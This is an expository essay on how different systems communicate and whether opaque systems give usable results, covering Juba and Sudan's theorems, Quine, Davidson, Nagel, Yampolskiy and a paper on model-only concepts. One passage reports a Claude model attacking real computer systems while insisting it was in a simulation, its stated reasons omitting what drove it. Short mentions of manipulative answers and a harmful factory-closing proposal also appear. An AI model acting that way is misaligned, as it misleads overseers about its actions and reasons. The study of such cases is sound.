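# How different two systems can be and still communicate, and whether systems nobody understands can give useful results

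## What communication requires, and what makes a system opaque

Communication is the transfer of content from one system to another through signals. The systems may be people, animals or machines, and the signals may be words, calls, radio pulses or lists of numbers. Two people who grew up together communicate easily because they share a language, similar bodies and many memories. Philosophers, linguists, biologists and computer scientists have asked how much of this two systems can lack and still communicate. A second question has arisen mostly since computers began to produce answers that their own programmers cannot explain. Can a system that nobody understands still give valuable results, and do people later learn to explain them?

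*Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) starts with an example of the first problem. An extraterrestrial, Alice, sends a radio transmission to a human, Bob. Bob can record every pulse, but he has no dictionary and knows nobody who speaks both languages, so he cannot tell whether the message is a greeting or a weather report. The questions are how he should reply and whether he could ever find out that he had understood her.

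*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) gives an engineering example of the second problem. Thompson used a program to search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The program tried random settings of 100 cells on a real chip, kept and recombined the settings that did better, made small random changes, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. The resulting circuit worked, but Thompson could not fully explain why. When he froze the cells to see which ones mattered, he found that a few did even though no wire led from them to the output. He could only guess at how they affected the circuit, for example by interacting through the power supply.

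Bob and the engineer must each decide whether to rely on the output of a source whose inner workings they cannot see. The engineer knows what the output means (a high voltage for one tone, a low voltage for the other) but not why the source produces it. Bob doesn't know what his source's output means or why the source produces it.

### Signals, reference and use

In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) distinguished the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately, the semantic problem of conveying the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem of how the message affects the receiver's conduct. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, which Weaver was explaining to a wider public, deals only with the technical problem. As Weaver notes in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, a meaningful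 message and pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. So Bob may have a flawless recording of the pulses and be no closer to understanding what they mean.

Two parties share a reference when they connect a signal with the same thing. A signal can be useful without a shared reference or full understanding, although people tend to assume that understanding consists in sharing references and that use follows from it. Someone who receives the combination of a safe can open it without knowing why the owner chose those digits. Juba and Sudan imagine that Alice and Bob have been talking for some time with a few symmetrical pairs of words swapped, so that Alice takes "left" to mean "right" and "clockwise" to mean "counter-clockwise". The conversation makes perfect sense to both of them unless something in their situation exposes the swap. Juba and Sudan conclude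 that a theory of communication has to count such a conversation as a success, and that the first question is what Bob hopes to get out of talking to Alice.

The standard therefore depends on the receiver. As a working definition, *usable meaning* is content that lets the receiver do or know something it could not without the message. This excludes a signal that the receiver merely records. It does not require the receiver's idea to match the sender's in every respect, which nobody could establish even between two neighbours.

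Any exchange also draws on *common ground*, the facts, experiences, concepts and habits of expression that the two systems share before they communicate. It is easy to assume too much common ground. Juba and Sudan discuss Freudenthal's earlier scheme for sending mathematics, physics and even simple stories by radio to a recipient who knows no human language. Freudenthal claimed that any sufficiently humanlike recipient could follow it. Juba and Sudan point out that "humanlike" covers a long list of assumptions about how the recipient will interpret the messages.

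### Four ways of being far apart

The simplest difference between two systems is a difference of code, where both have the same things to convey but use different signals for them. For example, a new printer and an old computer can both handle the task of putting a page on paper, but their commands don't match. The usual remedy is a driver, which is software written by someone who knows both machines. A driver is one example of a *translator*, a rule that turns one system's messages or internal states into another's. Bob has nobody available to write a translator.

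Systems can also differ in their concepts, and then a new list of labels may not be enough. The physicist Steven Weinberg remarked that if a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would be hard to recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the remark to show that large-scale patterns need their own descriptions. Two systems would face a similar problem if one tracked only molecules and the other used only temperatures and currents. Both could describe the same glass of water, but neither would have words for what the other was describing. Translating between them would require physics that relates the motion of molecules to temperatures and currents.

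Systems can also differ in their senses or experience. Radio telescopes detect waves that humans cannot sense, and Humphreys observes that other instruments must process the telescopes' output before a person can take it in. The processed picture gives an astronomer plenty of usable meaning, such as where a source is and how bright it is. Philosophers dispute whether any message could also convey what it would be like to sense radio waves directly, but the astronomer does not need an answer to do her work.

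Finally, two systems can differ in ability, and a shared language doesn't remove that difference. Suppose Bob and Alice speak the same language perfectly, but she can compute far more than he can. Bob wants to know whether his computer has a virus, which is Juba and Sudan's example of a goal he might have. Alice tells him it does. He understands her, but he may be unable to confirm her answer or follow the reasoning behind it.

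Real pairs of systems usually differ in several of these ways at once, and success with one kind of difference isn't necessarily evidence about another. For example, successfully converting one printer's commands into another's is evidence about systems that use different codes, but not about animals with senses that people lack.

### Intelligibility as a matter of degree

Two systems usually understand each other only partly. Komarova and Niyogi (2004), in *Optimizing the mutual intelligibility of linguistic agents in a shared world*, give a way to measure how much. They treat a language as a table of how strongly each signal is associated with each meaning. The table determines how likely a user is to choose signal *s* to convey meaning *m*, and how likely she is to interpret *s* as *m* when she hears it. Primate alarm calls are a simple example, with one sound for each of a few things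 to report.

Now let the first agent speak and the second listen. For each meaning, take the chance that the speaker picks a given signal, multiply it by the chance that the listener reads that signal correctly, and add up over all the signals. Then average over meanings, giving each one a weight σ(*m*) equal to how often the need to convey it arises:

$$P_{1\to 2}=\sum_i \sigma(m_i)\sum_j p_1(s_j\mid m_i)\,q_2(m_i\mid s_j)$$

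Here *p*₁ stands for the speaker's choices and *q*₂ for the listener's readings. The same sum with the roles exchanged gives $P_{2\to 1}$, and mutual intelligibility is the average of the two:

$$F=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{1\to 2}+P_{2\to 1}\right)$$

*F* runs from 0, where no meaning ever gets across, to 1, where every meaning always does.

Two agents might use the signals "ba", "du" and "ki" for three meanings that come up equally often: food, water and danger. If both agents use "ba" for food, "du" for water and "ki" for danger, the listener recovers every meaning and *F* = 1. If the second agent instead uses "du" for danger and "ki" for water, food still gets through, but each agent mistakes the other's signal for water as danger and the signal for danger as water. Only one meaning in three gets through in each direction, so *F* = 1/3.

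| The two codes | *F* |
|---|---|
| Identical, one signal for each meaning | 1 |
| Two words swapped | 1/3 |
| All three words moved round by one place | 0 |
| Identical, but "du" covers both water and danger | 2/3 |
| One agent has no danger in its code, the rest agrees | 2/3 |
| One agent speaks and interprets at random | 1/3 |

The pair whose three words have all swapped meanings scores 0, lower than a pair in which one agent guesses, but is the easiest to repair. A translator with three entries would raise its score to 1. No translator can do that for the pair that uses "du" for both water and danger, because the speaker's signal does not carry the difference. A low score can therefore result from mismatched labels or from lost information, and the score alone does not show which.

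Two systems don't need the same code to communicate well. Suppose an agent has two meanings and two words, and both chooses and interprets words correctly three times in four. It communicates with an exact copy of itself successfully with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 5/8. With a partner that always uses the right word and always takes words at their main meaning, the probability rises to 3/4. Komarova and Niyogi conclude that to communicate well with a speaker, a machine may need to learn something other than a copy of that speaker's language.

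The score also depends on how often each meaning comes up in the agents' world. If food accounts for 98 per cent of what the pair with two swapped words need to mention, and water and danger for 1 per cent each, their *F* rises from 1/3 to 0.98 with no change in either code. But when one agent warns of a leopard, the other will still take the warning to mean water. The score weights each meaning by how often it occurs and ignores how much depends on it, so a high average rate of successful translation can hide rare but serious errors.

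A deeper limitation is that whoever computes *F* must already have a list of meanings that applies to both agents. That is reasonable for two people, or for two programs in a simulated world. In the glass of water example, it assumes the very thing in question, because the molecule-tracker and the temperature-thinker do not divide the world into the same items. The measure handles differences of code well, but it records a missing concept only as a blank and does not represent differences in ability. It also has to be computed by an onlooker who knows what the speaker meant. Bob cannot work out his own score because he does not know what Alice meant.

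### Checking without understanding

Bob can sometimes test what he gets. Suppose he needs two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. The obvious method is to divide by one prime number after another, which fails 168 times before he reaches 1,009. But if someone proposes 1,009 and 1,013, he can check the answer with a single multiplication. The check works no matter who proposed the numbers, or whether they calculated, guessed or consulted an oracle.

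*Checking* means finding out whether a result is right without understanding how it was produced. A weak system stands to gain most from a strong one that it does not understand or trust when problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. Juba and Sudan's advice to Bob is "Trust, but check", and they prove that in certain settings checking can take the place of a shared language. But many important claims are hard to check, such as the claim that a drug will have no ill effects in thirty years.

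Even a good check supports only the specific claim it tests. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) gives the example of a climate simulation that yields a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. Confirming that the computer solved the model's equations correctly does not establish that the sea will rise by that much. Tests on physical devices are also limited by the conditions in which they are run. Thompson's program scored each candidate circuit on ten half-second bursts of sound. A perfect score is good evidence that the circuit will handle similar bursts on the same chip, but weaker evidence that it will work on a hot day or on a different chip. One practical reason to understand why the circuit worked is that this would help to predict how it will behave in such untested conditions.

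### Opaque and incomprehensible

Discussions of opaque systems usually start with two definitions by Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. A process is *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not possibly know all this, given the kind of being they are. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro explains that ordinary opacity depends on what a person knows and can disappear as they learn more, while essential opacity depends on a fixed capacity and may lessen but never disappears. Both kinds are relative to a person and come in degrees.

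The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, lists the sources that earlier writers had named: a user without the technical skill, a builder who did not follow good practice, and the nature of the human mind. Teaching may fix a lack of skill, and better documentation may fix poor practice. Alvarado himself argues that some opacity does not come from the person's limitations at all. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, calls a process opaque when the responsible person cannot follow its steps in time for the decision. A calculation that takes six months to trace is opaque to a doctor who must act this afternoon. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds, too, are often opaque to one another in this sense, and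 sometimes to themselves.

Beisbart agrees with Humphreys that a simulation involves too many computations for anyone to check by hand, but he finds Humphreys's definition of opacity unclear and too narrow. It leaves open what counts as a relevant element of a simulation. If the elements are large, such as the state of the model at each date, a scientist can know them. If they are single additions, nobody can go through them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Two cases suggest that this is the better account. When a computer adds up a billion numbers, nobody could survey the steps, but we understand how it gets the total. Thompson's circuit has so few cells that he could draw all of it in one diagram, but the diagram did not explain how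 the circuit worked.

An *opaque system* is one whose workings nobody can at present explain, though its outputs can be observed. An *incomprehensible system* is one whose workings no human could grasp, however long they studied it. The two are easily confused. Princeton University (2025) describes how Kaushik Sengupta's group uses AI to design wireless chips, starting from the required performance and working backwards to a circuit. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says of the results, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." If he means that nobody understands the chips yet, he is claiming that they are opaque, and the people who work with them are well placed to say so. Taken literally, "cannot" also covers every engineer who will ever study the chips, which would make them incomprehensible. Failure to explain them so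 far is only weak evidence for that. The stronger claim needs an argument, about the limits of human thought or about the system, that would hold however much anyone learned.

### Neural networks

Many of the systems in question today are *neural networks*, programs that pass numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. The numbers that the network computes between its input and its output are its *internal state*, also called its activations. A *representation* is a pattern in those numbers that reliably tracks something and affects what the network does. An *embedding* is a list of numbers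 that stands for an item such as a word, a sentence or a picture, and training tends to give similar lists to items that occur in similar settings. A *language model* is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Most language models in public use are then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions.

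An engineer who has the program can print all of these numbers, which nobody can do for a brain, and may still be unable to explain why the network gave the answer it did. Training begins from different random weights, so the list of numbers that stands for "water" in one network will generally look nothing like the list in another. The two lists may represent the same concept, like two words for the same thing, or the networks may have divided up the world differently, in which case a dictionary would not be enough to translate between them.

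## Philosophical arguments about meanings that cannot be translated

Philosophers have asked whether two systems could divide up the world so differently that nobody could translate between them. Outsiders have learned human languages of every sort, so philosophers have no wholly untranslatable language to study. Their arguments rest on imagined cases and on the evidence available to a translator.

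### Rival translations of the same speech

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no interpreter knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then says the word in front of rabbits and other things and notes when speakers agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Speakers would agree on the same occasions whether "gavagai" meant the rabbit, the part or the stage.

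She might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to suggest that "gavagai" means the whole animal. But she has to ask in the local language, so she must already have translated its expression for "is the same as". A rival linguist who thinks that "gavagai" means "rabbit part" can translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", so he would expect a yes too. Every further test depends on other words, which he can also reinterpret to fit his translation. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say or would say and still contradict each other, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

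Quine sketched these adjustments for a few expressions and did not write two rival manuals for a whole language, so it is debatable how far the method extends. If he is right, the problem is that a language has too many acceptable translations. Two linguists with different translations will both find the rabbit, so this matters little for practical use, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what a speaker or a neural network actually represents. Later theorems give conditions under which the concepts of two systems must correspond, but Quine's linguist cannot be sure that any of those conditions holds.

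### Recognising a language that nobody can translate

Quine's linguist knows that she is listening to a language. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asked how anyone could know this if translation failed completely. He was arguing against the doctrine that different peoples or periods organise experience through different systems of concepts, so that the beliefs of one may have no counterpart in another. He thought that defenders of this doctrine tend to undercut their own examples. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated" with each other, and then explained in English what various Hopi sentences meant.

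Davidson treats two groups as having different conceptual schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other. Suppose someone claims that Alice, the extraterrestrial whose radio pulses Bob has recorded, has a language that cannot be translated into ours. That person would need a reason to call the pulses a language. But speaking a language involves having many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how Bob could attribute a particular complicated belief to Alice without interpreting anything she sends. An intermediary wouldn't help. If a Saturnian whose language we could translate told us that he was translating Plutonian, we would be relying on our translation of Saturnian for the claim that he was translating at all.

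Davidson argues against the idea that something counts as a conceptual scheme because it fits experience, whether or not we can translate it. He argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an untranslatable scheme of this kind would be "largely true but not translatable". He doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". In each statement, the right-hand side translates the sentence quoted on the left.

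This appeal to Tarski seems too weak to support Davidson's conclusion. Tarski's requirement applies to a theory of truth stated in a particular language, such as English. If some Plutonian sentences had no English translation, nobody could write an adequate theory of truth for them in English, but it would not follow that the Plutonians had no truths to tell one another.

Davidson's treatment of partial failure is more persuasive. Suppose you see a ketch sail by, and your companion admires the "yawl". (Both are two-masted boats, with the smaller mast in different places.) He may have misidentified the boat, or he may use the word differently. If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. You can decide this only because you assume he is right about most other things, including that there is a boat out there. Davidson calls this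 policy charity and thinks interpreters have no choice about it. Without a large body of presumed agreement, nothing the speaker says could count as evidence of either a false belief or an unfamiliar concept.

He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours, but he denies that this shows everyone shares one scheme. He mainly establishes a limit on evidence, namely that claims of untranslatability are credible only against a background of successful translation. He mentions in passing that he will ignore asymmetries, cases in which one party can translate the other's language but not the reverse.

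### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel's reply, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), depends on such an asymmetry. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reports that Nagel took Davidson to be committed to the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive, where "we" means beings with roughly our mental powers. Nagel asks us to consider people who permanently have a mental age of nine. There are truths they will never grasp because they can never acquire the concepts. There could also be beings who understand things we never could, just as we understand things these people never could.

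The people in Nagel's example can never learn what they are missing, unlike someone who has never seen snow, who may be unable to conceive of it falling but can learn. Because their limit is permanent, it illustrates the sort that would make a system incomprehensible and not merely opaque.

Edward thinks that Nagel has only explained why his own view is the natural one to hold, which does not refute Davidson, just as explaining why people believe in free will does not refute determinism. Davidson appealed to Tarski to argue for departing from the natural view, and Nagel never discusses that argument.

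In Edward's own example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. Both players explain this and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and tests suggest that it never will in positions this complex. The child has all the concepts, including "king", "move" and "checkmate", but cannot put them together. Davidson could therefore accept that superior beings know things we could never understand, and still hold that every truth they state can be translated into our language, even where we could not follow the translation.

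Nagel's example shows that a permanent limit on understanding is conceivable, though not that any truths lie beyond the human limit. It also weakens the most ambitious reading of Davidson. The people in the example can talk with other adults about food, weather and games, which gives them the background of successful translation that Davidson requires. They also hear adults talk about orbits, cannot follow, and then see the eclipse happen on the predicted day. They would have good reason to think that the talk of orbits has content, even though they could not translate it. They would find it harder to tell whether they lacked a concept or, like the chess child, an ability. Together, the two arguments leave room for a partial, one-way failure of translation, but give little support to the idea of a recognisable language that we cannot translate at all.

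### Concepts that only a model has

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that a partial failure of this sort may exist inside large language models. They take a particular model and let *M* be the set of distinctions that it represents and uses. *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to human concepts, such as location, sentiment or refusal of a request. What remains is

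$$X = M\setminus H$$

They call the members of *X* *xeno-representations*, distinctions that the model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists.

Neither novelty nor the lack of a single word is enough to put something in *X*. Nobody has met a mermaid, but anyone who knows about women and fish can understand the idea. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can grasp the difference without them. A better candidate would be a pattern in the model's internal state that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person would say that each involves an overturned expectation, but the model might be grouping them by a more exact relation that "overturned expectation" only approximates.

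Pierucci and colleagues also give the example of the point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a point always exists, because anyone can average two lists of numbers, but they say its existence is of no interest unless the model does something systematic with it.

All of these cases are imagined. The paper proposes a search for xeno-representations but reports no confirmed ones. It also discusses a real investigation by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, into tests in which Claude attacked real computer systems. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Pierucci and colleagues say this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. They use it to illustrate how a model's readable account of its reasons can leave out some of what drives its actions.

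Their best argument for searching is that researchers' methods so far have favored concepts people can name. To find a concept in a network, a researcher usually starts with a human label, collects examples that fit it and examples that don't, and looks for a difference in the activations. Even methods that begin without labels tend to be judged successful when people can name what they find. So it is unsurprising that the concepts found so far look familiar, and their familiarity is little evidence about what else is there. But this bias gives no positive reason to think that *X* contains anything. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect *H* to be large, since language models learn mostly from human writing.

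The paper also uses the word "adequate" too loosely. One of its hypothetical examples, the "echoid", makes distant positions in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. The paper says that people could describe the echoid completely in human terms, which by its own definition seems to put it in *H*. The boundary between *H* and *X* may also move over time, because people may develop concepts for distinctions they cannot name today. The paper itself anticipates "eventual semantic understanding" of some of these structures. Membership of *X* would then show only that people do not understand a representation at present, not that it is incomprehensible.

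Davidson would ask what justifies calling an uninterpreted pattern a meaning. Researchers studying a network have a kind of evidence that Bob lacks, because they can change the pattern directly and measure what happens to the output. Pierucci and colleagues set out this procedure in detail. It could show that the pattern affects the output. To call the pattern a representation, researchers must also show that it tracks something. That requires at least identifying the inputs that activate it, and a list of those inputs would already be a crude translation.

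### Counting descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. Let *Z* be the set of all internal states that a network could have at some point in its computation. A property is any subset of *Z*, made up of the states that have the property. A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. One can list these strings, shortest first, as $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and so on, so the descriptions are countable.

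In the idealised case, activations can take any value on a continuous scale and *Z* is infinite. Cantor's theorem then implies that the subsets of *Z* cannot be put in a numbered list. We can show this by choosing a different state $z_n$ for each description $d_n$ and defining a new property that $z_n$ has exactly when $d_n$ does not apply to it. For every $n$, the new property differs from the one $d_n$ describes in the case of $z_n$, so no description in the list picks it out.

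Pierucci and colleagues concede that this strict gap disappears for real networks, because a computer stores each activation with finitely many digits. If there are *N* possible states, there are $2^N$ properties, and anyone could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it, though the list might be extremely long. With 1,000 activations that are each either on or off, *N* is $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, and an arbitrary property needs a table with that many entries. Pierucci and colleagues therefore use a gap between short descriptions and long ones instead.

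We can infer little about *M* even from this gap, because *M* contains only the distinctions that the network actually uses, and a network's weights are a finite description of every distinction it computes. For example, a single unit that reads those 1,000 activations and switches on when their weighted sum passes a threshold divides all $10^{301}$ states into two groups. At 16 bits each, the 1,000 weights and the threshold specify this division in 16,016 bits, or about two kilobytes. The vast majority of the $2^N$ properties, which are the ones the counting argument is about, have no description nearly so short, so no such unit computes them. Whole networks have far more weights, but the same reasoning applies.

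So a xeno-representation, if one exists, would have a description, but it might not have a short one that people could understand without running the network. "Unit 512 is on" is short, but it only points to a place in the weights. Physicists could give a short description of Weinberg's glass of water in terms of temperature only after they had developed that concept. Whether similar concepts remain to be found for what networks compute, and whether human minds could hold them, are empirical questions that counting possible properties cannot settle.

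### Complete explanations and useful ones

The argument that advanced AI will be incomprehensible has a similar problem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system's decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation of it. His example is a network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. An exact account of every contribution is a copy of the network and makes nothing clearer.

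He supports the claim with a result about compressing data. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only four of two digits, so no method can shorten all eight and still let a reader recover each one. He argues that some decisions will similarly have no explanation shorter than the full model. But the result only implies that some strings cannot be compressed. It gives no reason to think that a trained system's decisions are among them, and people usually leave details out of an explanation on purpose.

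Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given system of axioms, and he concludes that some decisions cannot be explained. This argument does not distinguish why a program gave an answer from whether the answer was right. If a program halts with an answer, a record of its steps proves that it gives that answer for that input, although the record may be too long to read. Gödel's theorem could matter to whether the answer was right.

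The remaining argument is close to Nagel's. Adults tell a five-year-old a simplified story about where babies come from because the child could not follow the full one, and a superintelligent system might have to do the same with us. Yampolskiy suggests that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. Like Nagel's argument, this makes a limit conceivable without showing where it lies. IQ ranks people against one another, and it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score. People also get beyond what they can hold in their heads by writing things down and dividing up the work.

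Yampolskiy gives good reason to expect that no explanation of a very complicated decision will be both complete and easy to follow. This conclusion depends heavily on the demand for complete accuracy. Even an explanation of why a kettle boils fails that standard, since any account a person could follow leaves out nearly every molecule. Yampolskiy accepts that people are black boxes too, and cites their inability to say how they recognise faces. That makes his conclusion more general and less alarming. Someone refused a mortgage may need only a much less complete explanation, such as whether a higher income would have changed the result.

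Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, considers the opposite case, in which the machine is the one that does not understand. She argues that programs take part in communication although they understand nothing of what they process. They can translate Chinese, for example, although neither they nor their programmers need to know any. They find regularities in text that people wrote, and people also help to tune them and give them feedback. Esposito follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication does not require the participants to share thoughts. Readers of an article cannot access its author's mind. They use the text to form their own thoughts, which depend on their history and interests, and they can do the same with a program's output.

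This fits well with a standard of usable meaning that depends on the receiver. It does so even if the programs do understand something, which Esposito denies with more assertion than argument, because users still have to make their own sense of the output. However, Luhmann's condition is easy to meet. A patient who misreads a warning on a medicine bottle as permission has also used the text to form his own thoughts. The receiver's satisfaction alone cannot distinguish information from error, so a further condition is needed. Esposito's account of why the programs are useful also relies on their human material, so it gives no reason to expect the same from a source that has never had any, such as Alice.

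Yampolskiy and Esposito can both be right about who fails to understand whom, but they differ on how much this matters. Yampolskiy fears that people who grow used to unexplained answers won't be able to tell when a system starts to give wrong or manipulative ones. Esposito also worries about control, and notes that a system asked to reduce workplace injuries drastically might propose closing the factory for good. A manager can reject that proposal without understanding the system, but might miss a slower or less visible harm.

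## Theorems on getting useful help without a shared language

Quine's linguist could not settle which of two translations was correct, and Bob has even less to work with, since he has only Alice's radio pulses. Juba and Sudan ask whether Bob can get usable meaning out of Alice without solving that problem. They give him a question he cannot answer alone, make Alice far more powerful than he is, and prove which questions she can help him with. Their theorems hold wherever the assumptions do, but they don't establish how many real pairs of systems meet those assumptions.

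### Helpful Alices and universal Bobs

In the model, Alice and Bob take turns sending each other strings of 0s and 1s. Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move can win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. He is a computer program that can toss coins, and his running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of his question. Alice can answer all such questions, but Bob does not know how to ask her one or how to read her reply.

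Bob can't get help from an Alice who never replies or who replies at random. Juba and Sudan call Alice *helpful* if at least one efficient program would get the right answer from her at least two times in three, whatever messages she had received before. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as Bob likes. Such a program, called a *protocol*, determines what to send to Alice and how to turn her replies into an answer, so it translates in both directions. Bob doesn't have the protocol and knows only that one exists.

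Alice must be able to help whatever messages came earlier, because Bob will send her a lot of nonsense before he finds the right protocol. A cash machine that keeps your card after three wrong PINs is not helpful in this sense. An Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses her answer on heads is also unhelpful, because Bob cannot find out the tosses, even though someone who knew them could read her perfectly.

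A *universal* Bob gets the right answer from every helpful Alice in reasonable time. He must also give a wrong answer at most one time in three, whether or not Alice is helpful.

### Guessing a protocol and testing it

Bob guesses a protocol, tests it, and tries another if it fails. He doesn't know the right answer, so he needs another way to check Alice's. If he had asked for the factors of a number, he could multiply them, but nobody knows a similarly short check for who wins at Hex. He therefore uses an *interactive proof*, in which a weak party (the verifier) questions a strong party (the prover) that it has no reason to trust.

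A colour-blind man can carry out a simple interactive proof. He has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If they don't, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So 20 right answers in a row give him very good evidence that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

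The problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in the class *PSPACE*. A computer can solve these problems using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Adi Shamir completed the proof around 1990. Hex is among the hardest problems in the class, called *PSPACE-complete*, because a program can quickly rewrite any question in PSPACE as a question about a Hex position.

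Bob needs this rewriting because he has no way to explain to Alice what an interactive proof is. The question "What should a perfect prover reply at this point?" is itself in PSPACE, so he can turn it into a Hex position and ask her who wins. The whole method goes like this:

1. Bob lists all possible protocols, roughly from the shortest up. He picks one, sets a limit on its running time, and guesses that the answer to his own question is yes (or no).
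2. He plays the verifier and tests that guess. Whenever the verifier needs a reply from the prover, he rewrites the request as a Hex position, puts it to Alice through the protocol he is trying, and uses whatever comes out.
3. He repeats the test until luck can hardly matter. If the verifier accepts most of the time, Bob announces his guess as the answer. If it doesn't, he tries the opposite guess or another protocol.

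He comes back to earlier protocols with longer time limits, so one that never finishes cannot hold him up.

A wrong protocol will usually turn Alice's replies into garbage. This only wastes time, because an interactive proof resists even a prover who is trying to mislead the verifier. When Bob reaches a protocol that works with Alice, he has in effect a perfect prover, and the test succeeds. This proves Juba and Sudan's first theorem, that for every PSPACE-complete problem there is a universal Bob. If Alice can handle one such problem, Bob can solve any other problem in PSPACE by rewriting it as that one.

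If Bob shared a language with Alice and trusted her completely, he could learn anything she knew. If he shared her language but did not trust her, he could use interactive proofs to solve problems in PSPACE, but no harder ones. Juba and Sudan find the same limit when Bob is willing to trust Alice but does not understand her.

### Why Bob cannot go beyond PSPACE

To prove the limit, Juba and Sudan must define what it means for Alice's language to be unknown. They suppose that she comes from a *semantically closed* class. This means that for every Alice in the class, and every reversible dictionary that a program can apply quickly in both directions, the class also contains an Alice who behaves the same way but sends and receives everything through that dictionary. For example, if one Alice in the class writes English, another writes English with every word spelled backwards.

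Their second theorem is that for any problem outside PSPACE, every Bob fails with some helpful Alice in the class. The proof has two cases. In the first, no Alice, however deceptive, can make Bob give wrong answers too often. A computer with polynomial memory could then solve the problem without Alice, by going through every reply she might send and calculating whether any series of replies would make Bob say yes more often than not. Since no Alice can mislead Bob, such a series exists only when the right answer is yes. The problem would therefore be in PSPACE, which contradicts the assumption.

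In the other case, some deceptive Alice fools Bob on some question. Let ℓ be the length in bits of the longest message he sends her while she does so. We can build a new Alice who answers messages of up to ℓ bits just as the deceptive one does, but gives honest help to anyone whose message starts with ℓ + 1 zeros. She counts as helpful, because a program that adds the zeros gets the truth from her. Bob never sends a message that long, so she fools him too.

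The second case is a little disturbing because knowing that Alice is helpful gives Bob no protection, since she may be helpful only to somebody else. It also affects his original question, whether his computer has a virus. Juba and Sudan suspect that detecting viruses correctly for every possible program may be a problem no computer can solve. In that case, Bob could not rely on an unfamiliar Alice to tell him whether he has a virus, even if she knew. He could still benefit if she pointed to a particular virus in a way that let him confirm it.

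### The password

Bob's search is too slow for many practical purposes. There are about $2^n$ protocols of length *n* bits, so each extra bit in the one he needs can double the work. It is natural to suspect that a cleverer Bob could do better.

In general he could not. Suppose that Alice can factor any number, but answers only queries that begin with one particular string of *k* bits and ignores all others. She is still helpful, because a program with the string built into it would get every answer. Bob sends a guess at the string, followed by 1,022,117. If two numbers come back, he multiplies them, and a correct product tells him that he has found the factors and the password together. Until then he learns almost nothing. A guess with one wrong bit meets the same silence as a guess with every bit wrong. If he can make a million tries a second, the search takes up to:

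| Length of password | Possible passwords | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

Somebody who knew the 60-bit password could send it to Bob in less space than eight characters of ordinary text. Nearly all of Bob's effort comes from having nobody to tell him the password.

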